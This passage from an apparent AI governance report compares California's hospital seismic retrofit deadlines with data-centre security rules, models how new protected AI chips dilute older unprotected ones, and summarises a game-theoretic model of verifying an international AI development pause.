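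More recent figures are harder to interpret. World Journal's *灣區醫院重建 接軌抗震新標準*, a 2026 Chinese-language newspaper report, says that 45% of hospitals fell short of the 2030 standard in 2025. In 2018 the share was 95% when equipment was counted and 67% when only structures were, so the newer figure may cover only structures. HCO News' *Navigating California’s HCAI 2030 Seismic Compliance for Hospitals* reports that only 65% of hospitals met the 2020 life-safety requirements. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 count, in which 82% of hospitals already had no collapse-risk buildings.

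### What the 2030 deadline could cost

Preston and colleagues estimated in 2019 that hospitals would have to spend between $34 billion and $143 billion to meet the 2030 deadline. The California Hospital Association, which wanted the rules relaxed, paid for the study. The estimate leaves out what hospitals had already spent on buildings at risk of collapse.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knew how many owners would retrofit and how many would rebuild. The researchers collected costs for 147 buildings at 68 hospitals, some from finished projects but most from plans, and applied the averages to the whole state. Buildings that needed structural work contained 27,255 beds. Strengthening them would cost an average of $462,000 per bed, and replacing them $3.07 million:

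27,255 × $462,000 ≈ $12.6 billion

27,255 × $3.07 million ≈ $83.6 billion.

Adding buildings without beds and the work on equipment brings the totals to $25 billion and $105 billion. If construction prices rise by 4% a year, these become $32 billion and $132 billion. The published range also assumes that a rush to meet the deadline pushes price rises to 8% a year from 2025. At the steady 4%, if owners replace a share w of the buildings and retrofit the rest, the cost in billions of dollars is roughly

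32 + 100w,

or $62 billion if they replace 30%.

Retrofit costs varied widely between buildings, from $52,000 to $1.85 million per bed in the sample, even without the most extreme 5% at each end. The estimate leaves out interest, land and income lost during construction, which would raise the true cost. But hospitals would have spent some of the money anyway. Preston and colleagues calculate that ordinary renovation could account for up to $26 billion, a large part of the lower estimate.

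In 2002, RAND estimated that compliance would cost $41.7 billion, of which only $3 billion was strictly for earthquake safety. RAND later stopped separating seismic costs from the rest because a hospital that does a major retrofit must also meet current rules on matters such as fire safety and disabled access. *SB1953 and the Challenge of Hospital Seismic Safety in California* (2006) put the total at $45 billion to $110 billion before financing, which could double it.

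According to World Journal, the hospital association now says hospitals have spent $60 billion and need another $75 billion. Cost estimates for securing existing data centres could vary just as widely, especially if they include cooling and power upgrades that owners already want.

### Why lawmakers kept granting time

Many hospitals could not easily pay for retrofitting. The state provided little money, and hospitals cannot simply raise their prices, because government programmes and insurers largely set the rates hospitals receive. Preston and colleagues used a standard bankruptcy measure to classify 22% of hospitals as in severe financial distress. When they added the cost of retrofitting to the hospitals' debts, the share rose to 40%. Among public hospitals run by local health care districts, many of them small and rural, it rose from 32% to 76%. Among public hospitals owned by cities,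 counties or the University of California, it rose only from 48% to 52%, and these owners can usually borrow more easily.

Construction also takes beds out of use. The older buildings are often in the middle of a hospital campus and contain operating rooms and intensive care units. Staff have to move these departments before work can start, sometimes into space that also needs rebuilding. Bracing pipes above an operating room means closing the room or working at night for long periods. The finished building may hold fewer beds, because modern patient rooms are larger.

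Hospitals warned that some of them would close. The California Hospital Association's *2030 Seismic Requirements* argues that patients will lose care if buildings that miss the deadline have to shut. It also argues that hospitals will already be safe from collapse by then. This second argument is stronger, because keeping a hospital open after an earthquake is worth less than preventing its collapse, and the region coped with eight evacuations after the Northridge earthquake. Preston and colleagues discuss requiring enough earthquake-ready beds in each region instead of in every hospital, perhaps with tradable permits.

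The evidence on whether the law caused hospitals to close is mixed. Of 28 California hospitals that closed between 2001 and 2005, 19 had collapse-risk buildings, but RAND did not conclude that the law was the cause. Hospitals also survive financial trouble more often than most companies. In one national study of rural hospitals, 24% were in medium or high distress, and only 3.4% of those closed.

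Nurses' unions opposed extensions in 2006, 2009 and 2024. In National Nurses United's *Nurses applaud governor’s veto of S.B. 1432*, the president of the California Nurses Association points out that hospitals had more than three decades to prepare. Becker’s Hospital Review's *California nurse group urges governor to veto bill delaying earthquake safety measures* reports the union's claim that a major earthquake would force one in four hospitals to evacuate and close. Only 9% of the county's hospitals evacuated after the Northridge earthquake, though a larger earthquake could do more damage.

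The hospitals had more influence in the legislature. The Bill 1432 extension passed both houses with no votes against it, according to The Bond Buyer. A closed local hospital is an immediate problem for the lawmaker who represents the area, whereas a stronger building helps only if an earthquake comes. But Newsom did not reject every extension. KFF Health News' *California Hospitals Scramble on Earthquake Retrofits as State Limits Extensions* quotes his view that hospitals should get more time only "on a case-by-case basis", with a clear plan and strong enforcement.

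### Each extension makes waiting more attractive

Suppose a retrofit costs $100 million today, construction prices rise by 7% a year and the hospital's cost of capital is 6%. Waiting five years raises the bill to $140 million, or about $105 million in today's money, so waiting loses money. But if there is a one-in-three chance that the state will halve the requirement in the meantime, the expected cost of waiting falls to about $87 million in today's money, which is less than the cost of retrofitting now.

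Under California's original rules, an old hospital building that needed structural work had to reach the highest rating, above that of many newer buildings the law already accepted. In 2017 the state introduced a cheaper standard for old buildings. The change was reasonable, but it rewarded owners who had not yet started work. Preston and colleagues warn of a "noncompliance trap", in which owners expect every deadline to move and so do not prepare.

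California never repealed the 2008 requirement, but postponing it was a form of foreclosure because patients and staff went without the protection in the meantime. If a building has a 1% chance each year of an earthquake strong enough to destroy it, the chance is 13% over the 14 years the 1994 law originally allowed and 27% over the 31 years to January 2025. California was lucky that no earthquake since Northridge has seriously tested its hospitals.

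### What the deadlines achieved

The deadlines still did much more for old buildings than the 1973 Act had. The hospital association said on its page about the 2030 rules that every hospital would meet the life-safety standard by mid-2026. If that is right, the state eventually dealt with all the buildings at serious risk of collapse, about 18 years late. Some only needed a new rating, but owners strengthened, replaced or emptied many others.

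The first deadline also produced a list of weak buildings, which the state needed to measure progress and decide who deserved more time. Later extensions increasingly came with conditions, such as construction schedules and progress reports. Hospitals that do not yet comply must now also inform the public through notices on their campuses and yearly updates described in HCAI's *Hospital Seismic Safety*.

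An equivalent first step for AI would be to require every large data centre to report which security requirements it could meet and what it would take to meet the rest. Reporting would cost little compared with construction, and owners would find it harder to claim later that nobody had warned them.

### How far data centres resemble hospitals

Like a hospital, a data centre loses a lot of money when it closes for construction, and its owner could use that loss to argue for more time. A hospital's owner can also argue that patients need care nearby. California has 34 "critical access" hospitals, small ones generally more than 35 miles from the next hospital, and closing one could leave a whole area without emergency care. This argument would be much weaker for a data centre, unless hospitals or other essential services depended on that particular site. Its operator can send computing work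 to another site within seconds if there is spare capacity, and can move the chips if another site has enough power and cooling.

Unlike hospital owners, data-centre owners also have a regular chance to do construction work when they replace their chips. If the government published the standard early enough, most of them could probably meet a deadline five or six years away by doing the work during a planned replacement.

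The largest AI companies have far more money than most hospitals. The top of RAND's range, $143 billion for a whole state over more than a decade, is about a third of what the largest technology companies spent on capital projects in 2025 alone. Smaller companies that borrow to buy chips and rent them out may be financially closer to independent hospitals. If a deadline threatened to bankrupt them, lawmakers might delay it for everyone, including companies that could easily comply. Limiting extra time to owners who can prove they need it, as California did in 2024, would reduce that risk.

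Hospital owners can keep a weak building if they move acute care out of it. A security rule could similarly let an old data centre continue with ordinary work but ban the most valuable models from it. The owner would keep most of the building's income and so have less reason to fight the deadline. Regional targets, like tradable permits, would suit AI security less well, because a secure data centre cannot make up for a theft at a weak one, whereas a safe hospital can treat patients from a damaged one after an earthquake.

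## Chip generations since 2022: how fast unprotected hardware is replaced or outnumbered

Some of California's weakest hospital buildings stayed in use for about 17 years after their original deadline. Old AI chips lose importance much faster because manufacturers ship many new and faster ones every year. A government could therefore leave existing chips alone, require a safety feature on new ones, and wait for the new chips to outnumber the old. This approach would avoid most arguments over retrofits and exemptions, but it works much better for some rules than for others.

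### What Nvidia added without a mandate

When Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022, it described the chip as the first GPU with confidential computing, the mode that later made location checks possible. The H100 belongs to the Hopper generation, and Nvidia has launched two more generations since. The last column below is based on Nvidia's own product descriptions.

| Generation | Launched | First shipments | Security features added |
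|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | March 2022 | Third quarter of 2022 (Epoch AI) | Confidential computing and attestation on each chip; encrypted transfers to and from the host |
| Blackwell | March 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2024 (Epoch AI) | Encrypted scale-up links between chips |
| Rubin | January 2026 | Second half of 2026 | Confidential computing across a whole 72-GPU rack, including the host processors |

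No law required any of this. Nvidia added the features for commercial reasons, and ordinary sales then spread them quickly.

We can use Epoch AI's quarterly shipment estimates for each chip to work out how quickly newer chips outnumber older ones. The table below compares Hopper and later chips with the previous generation, Ampere, which here means the A100 and its version for China, the A800. Amounts are in H100-equivalents, which rate each chip by its peak 8-bit speed relative to an H100.

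| Shipped from 2022 to the end of | Ampere | Hopper and later | Ampere's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 230,000 | 39,000 | 86% |
| 2023 | 321,000 | 1.04 million | 23% |
| 2024 | 321,000 | At least 3.86 million | Under 8% |

Ampere's share fell from 86% to under 8% in two years, which didn't require anyone to scrap any chips. The amount of Ampere computing power rose by about 40% because Nvidia kept selling the chips until late 2023. About a million shipped in 2022 and 2023 combined, and many are probably still running.

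The true share was somewhat higher, since these totals leave out A100s that Nvidia sold before 2022. They also count every Hopper chip as protected, even though some operators may never have turned on confidential computing. American telephone carriers similarly failed to activate wiretap software that was already on their switches.

Without a rule requiring more, each new chip generation brings only the protections that buyers will pay for. None of the three generations appears to include an interlock or a tamper-resistant off-switch, which customers do not want and which need new silicon. Blackwell's encrypted links may even make a cluster harder to inspect with network taps.

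### How fast the stock is growing

If computing power grows by a factor g each year, it doubles every

T = 12/log₂(g) months.

Epoch AI has published several estimates of g. An older one, for the period since 2022, is that total capacity grew 3.3 times a year, doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 alone, a doubling time of 7.6 months. According to a November 2026 entry in its *AI chips*, capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, a doubling time of about 8.7 months.

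These figures and sales data both suggest that growth is slowing. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold growth in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Buyers may have been waiting for Rubin, from which Nvidia had booked no revenue by the end of July 2026.

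These are all estimates based on company reports and analysts' figures. Epoch AI's range for one chip model in one quarter typically extends about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central figure. Nine months is a reasonable working value for T, and the plausible range for the near future seems to be six to twelve months.

### How long the chips last

Very few data-centre GPUs wear out before their owners want to replace them. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google and Microsoft retired three older Nvidia models from their clouds after about seven to nine years, none of them because the chips had stopped working.

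The much-quoted failure rate of 9% a year for the H100 is a misreading of data from the training of Llama 3. Meta recorded 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days on 16,384 chips. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these and their memory another 72. At that rate, GPU and memory faults would cause about nine stoppages a year per 100 chips, but Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interruptions rather than permanent failures, and that a restart fixes most memory errors.

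Rates based on chips that technicians actually replaced are far lower. At one American supercomputing centre, the yearly rate was 0.36% for A100s and 0.82% for H100s. The centre replaced six chips in all, so the difference between the two models means little. Even at 1% a year, 94% of chips would last six years.

Owners therefore decide when chips retire, and investors have been arguing about when that will be. Companies depreciate a machine by spreading its cost over the years they expect to use it, so a longer assumed life raises reported profits. In January 2025 Meta extended the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years. *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026) reports that this cut the company's depreciation for the year by $2.92 billion. Also in 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five because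 AI was developing so quickly.

The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive. Rajgopal argues that this doesn't settle the matter, because a chip can run well and still be worth little next to a newer one. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable.

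For a safety rule, it matters only whether the old chips are still running, and recent prices suggest that they will be for some time. Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier, because computing power was scarce. Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest in the claim, as saying that the cycle people thought lasted four years probably lasts eight or more.

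There is some contrary evidence in Freedom Bunker's *Microsoft Pulls The Plug On Oracle AI Rental* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft stopped renting older Nvidia chips from Oracle because they no longer met its specifications. Oracle responded that it was renewing contracts for four-year-old GPUs at 20% above the original price. It can also rent the chips Microsoft gave up to other customers, so they may not be idle.

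Petrie and Aarne's range of 2.7 to 3.9 years, cited earlier, covers only frontier use. If a chip then does other work until it is eight years old, the probability that a rule arrives while it is in service rises from 11.5% over four years to about 22% over eight, at the 3% yearly chance used earlier.

### The dilution formula

Let S be the world's computing power on the day a rule takes effect. None of it complies, but every chip sold afterwards does. If the total doubles every T months, it reaches S × 2^(t/T) after t months. The old chips still amount to S at most, so their share is at most

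S/(S × 2^(t/T)) = 2^(−t/T).

After two years, the hardware installed at the start would make up about 6% of total computing power if the total doubles every six months, 16% if it doubles every nine, and 25% if it doubles every twelve.

Epoch AI's estimates for chips shipped from 2022 to the end of 2023 add up to about 1.57 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published two years later, puts the total above 15 million. The chips shipped by the end of 2023 therefore made up about 10% of the later total, or slightly more, because the earlier count leaves out several manufacturers.

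Retirement lowers the share further. Suppose that every chip retires at an age of N months and that the stock has been doubling every T months for a long time. Sales t months ago were then smaller than today's by a factor of 2^(−t/T). Adding up the surviving chips older than t months, and dividing by all the surviving chips, gives

(2^(−t/T) − 2^(−N/T))/(1 − 2^(−N/T)).

| Computing power doubles every | Old chips' share after 2 years, without retirement | Same, if chips retire after 6 years | Each year of delay multiplies the old stock by |
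|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6% | 6% | 4 |
| 9 months | 16% | 15% | 2.5 |
| 12 months | 25% | 24% | 2 |
| 24 months | 50% | 43% | 1.4 |

Retirement makes little difference at current rates of growth, because most chips in service at any time are too new to retire within two years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips from its totals for much the same reason. Growth reduces the old chips' share, but their number falls only when owners switch them off.

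The last column shows the effect of delay. If computing power doubles every nine months, a rule that arrives two years late leaves more than six times as much unprotected computing power as one that arrives on time.

The formula also assumes that every new chip complies. If a fraction u of new computing power does not, the unprotected share after t months is

u + (1 − u) × 2^(−t/T),

which never falls below u. Nvidia's chips make up just over 60% of the world's computing power, so a feature that only Nvidia adopted could leave u close to 40%. Almost half of all computing power would then still be unprotected after two years. A requirement limited to exports, such as the one in the Chip Security Act, misses even more, because Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. That may not matter for catching smugglers, but it would for a rule on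 how companies train their models.

### What the remaining chips can do

Even a small share of the world's AI chips provides a lot of computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in about eight months before the US Justice Department broke it up. At Epoch AI's price of $25,000 each, $160 million would buy 6,400 H100s, or about 0.04% of the global stock in early 2026. Connected in one cluster, those chips could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B in about three months, at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier.

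Better algorithms also let old chips do more. Suppose, for illustration, that each year researchers can get the same result with a third of the computing power needed the year before. After two years, an old chip can do nine times as much useful work. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored need about two and a half years to perform 10^24 operations, but after two years of such progress they could achieve the same result in a little over three months.

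Better algorithms increase what the old chips can do, even though nobody has bought any more of them. The danger comes from this absolute growth, since new chips benefit too and the old chips' share of the total does not rise. A limit based on the number of operations therefore has to fall over time, or it will permit steadily more capable models.

Old chips have some disadvantages that don't show up in a count of operations. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to late 2026, compared with 2.6 times for computing power, because newer chips have better memory and faster links. If both rates continued, chips from the start of the period would provide about 15% of computing power after two years but only about 5% of the capacity to run agents.

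Whether a small share of unprotected chips is reassuring depends on the purpose of the rule. If the rule is meant to monitor the largest training runs, a small share helps, because a developer that relied on old chips would fall behind and inspectors could concentrate on a limited number of old clusters. The share hardly matters for preventing model theft, since spies need only one unprotected copy. A developer can solve that problem by keeping its best models on protected chips, if it has enough of them.

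Resale could make old chips harder to supervise. Multiplayer.it describes a second-hand market for GPUs. Later buyers are likely to be smaller and less visible to governments than large cloud companies.

Chips may be resold less often than supporters of the resale market suggest. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *The Second Contract* that owners rarely move a rack once they have installed it. Loan agreements at CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, three companies that rent out AI chips, also bar them from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. But if one of these companies failed, its lenders could seize the chips and sell them. A rule that applied whenever a chip changed hands would at least cover those sales, provided the parties reported them.

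### When the rule comes late or growth slows

For a feature that needs new silicon, the formula applies from the date the first compliant chips ship, not the date a law passes. Suppose a manufacturer needs two years to redesign its chips and computing power doubles every nine months. The unprotected stock grows more than sixfold during the redesign. Its share of total computing power then takes another two years to fall to 16%, four years after the law passes.

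Even that is optimistic, because manufacturers keep selling old models after a new one appears. Nvidia shipped about 24,000 Ampere chips in the last quarter of 2023, more than a year after the first H100s. In the last quarter of 2024, when Blackwell chips were already shipping, it sold about 680,000 H100s and H200s. A law could ban sales of the old design after a set date, but buyers would probably stock up before then.

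Rubin is already shipping, so any new requirement for its circuits would have to wait for a later generation. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude from these lead times, in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, that research on such features cannot wait until governments need them. They suggest developing tools that governments and companies can later choose whether to use. Manufacturers would also have to put the circuits into their chips before anyone required them, which is harder to arrange than the research.

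Dilution also depends on continued growth, and some growth forecasts are pessimistic. ITPro's *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (2026) reports an estimate by the research company Gartner that AI providers will spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. Spending in those later years would average $1.5 trillion a year, a much slower rise than in recent years. Gartner does not expect revenue to cover the investment before 2032. Local politics could also slow construction. Freedom Bunker cites a count of nine US states whose governors or governors-elect have promised or imposed a pause on new sites. Those states have 41% of the country's planned data-centre capacity.

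If computing power took two years to double, half of it would still be unprotected two years after a rule. If the total stopped growing and owners replaced one sixth of their chips each year, two thirds would still be unprotected after two years. The unprotected share would probably be higher in practice, because most chips are still too young to retire after a boom.

What happens to old chips if growth slows would depend on the cause. If chip factories could not keep up with demand, owners would keep old chips longer. If electricity were the bottleneck, they might replace old chips sooner, because newer ones do more work for the same power. A collapse in demand would leave many old chips idle, but it would also make them cheap for anyone who wanted to use them for something forbidden. These are inferences, because the current boom has not yet included a long slowdown.

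In all of these cases, the buildings and grid connections remain when the chips are replaced. Installing fully compliant accelerators in an unshielded hall does not add the missing shielding.

### More computing power leaves less time to respond

An international agreement can also become harder to keep when new chips outnumber old ones. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that stop developing more capable AI but continue to buy chips. Computing power doubles every six months during the pause. The follower is six months behind the leader, and either country might secretly resume development.

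The follower can advance through its own research and by learning from what the leader has already done. Let a be the speed of its own research, G the gap in capability, and δ the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. While the leader stands still, the gap shrinks at a speed of a + δG. If a stays constant, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months.

Catching up takes longer than the original lag because there is less left to learn as the gap closes. In Gan's main example, a follower that starts cheating on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch up.

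In the full model, *a* grows with the follower's computing power, but four times the computing power only doubles the speed of research. A follower that waits before cheating starts from the same position but with more chips. If it starts cheating in month 12 of the pause, it needs 8.61 months to catch up, and if it starts in month 24, it needs 5.74. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

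Gan then asks whether the two countries would still pay for enough monitoring. In the example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. Inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month. If the other country has w months in which to respond, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw), and discovery leads to an open race. Cheating is not worthwhile if

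1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5,

which requires mw to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. That limits m to about 0.056, so the response time w has to be at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this at month 18.9, and from then on the agreement can no longer support itself.

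| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Countries need two months to restart development after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and doesn't learn from it | Never supportable |

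These results are illustrative, and Gan says they are not estimates. No evidence supports the values each country places on the outcomes. The model assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that the agreement does not affect how many chips the countries buy, and that the time available to respond to a secret advance by the leader stays at 12 months. It also treats being temporarily overtaken as a decisive loss, even though in the example a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still reach the most advanced level first.

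The result can also change considerably with the assumed risk of catastrophe. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with the much higher ones in the underlying scenario, cooperation is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The direction of the effect holds up better. As long as a country can use its new chips to cheat, having more of them lets it catch up sooner.

Gan's model does not distinguish protected chips from unprotected ones. If every new chip had controls that reliably kept it out of a secret project, a country could cheat only with the chips it already had when the controls began. Its catch-up time would stay at about a year or more instead of shrinking, though better algorithms could still shorten it. This inference holds only if the controls also cover the chips each country makes for itself, which a government planning to cheat would have the strongest reason to exempt.
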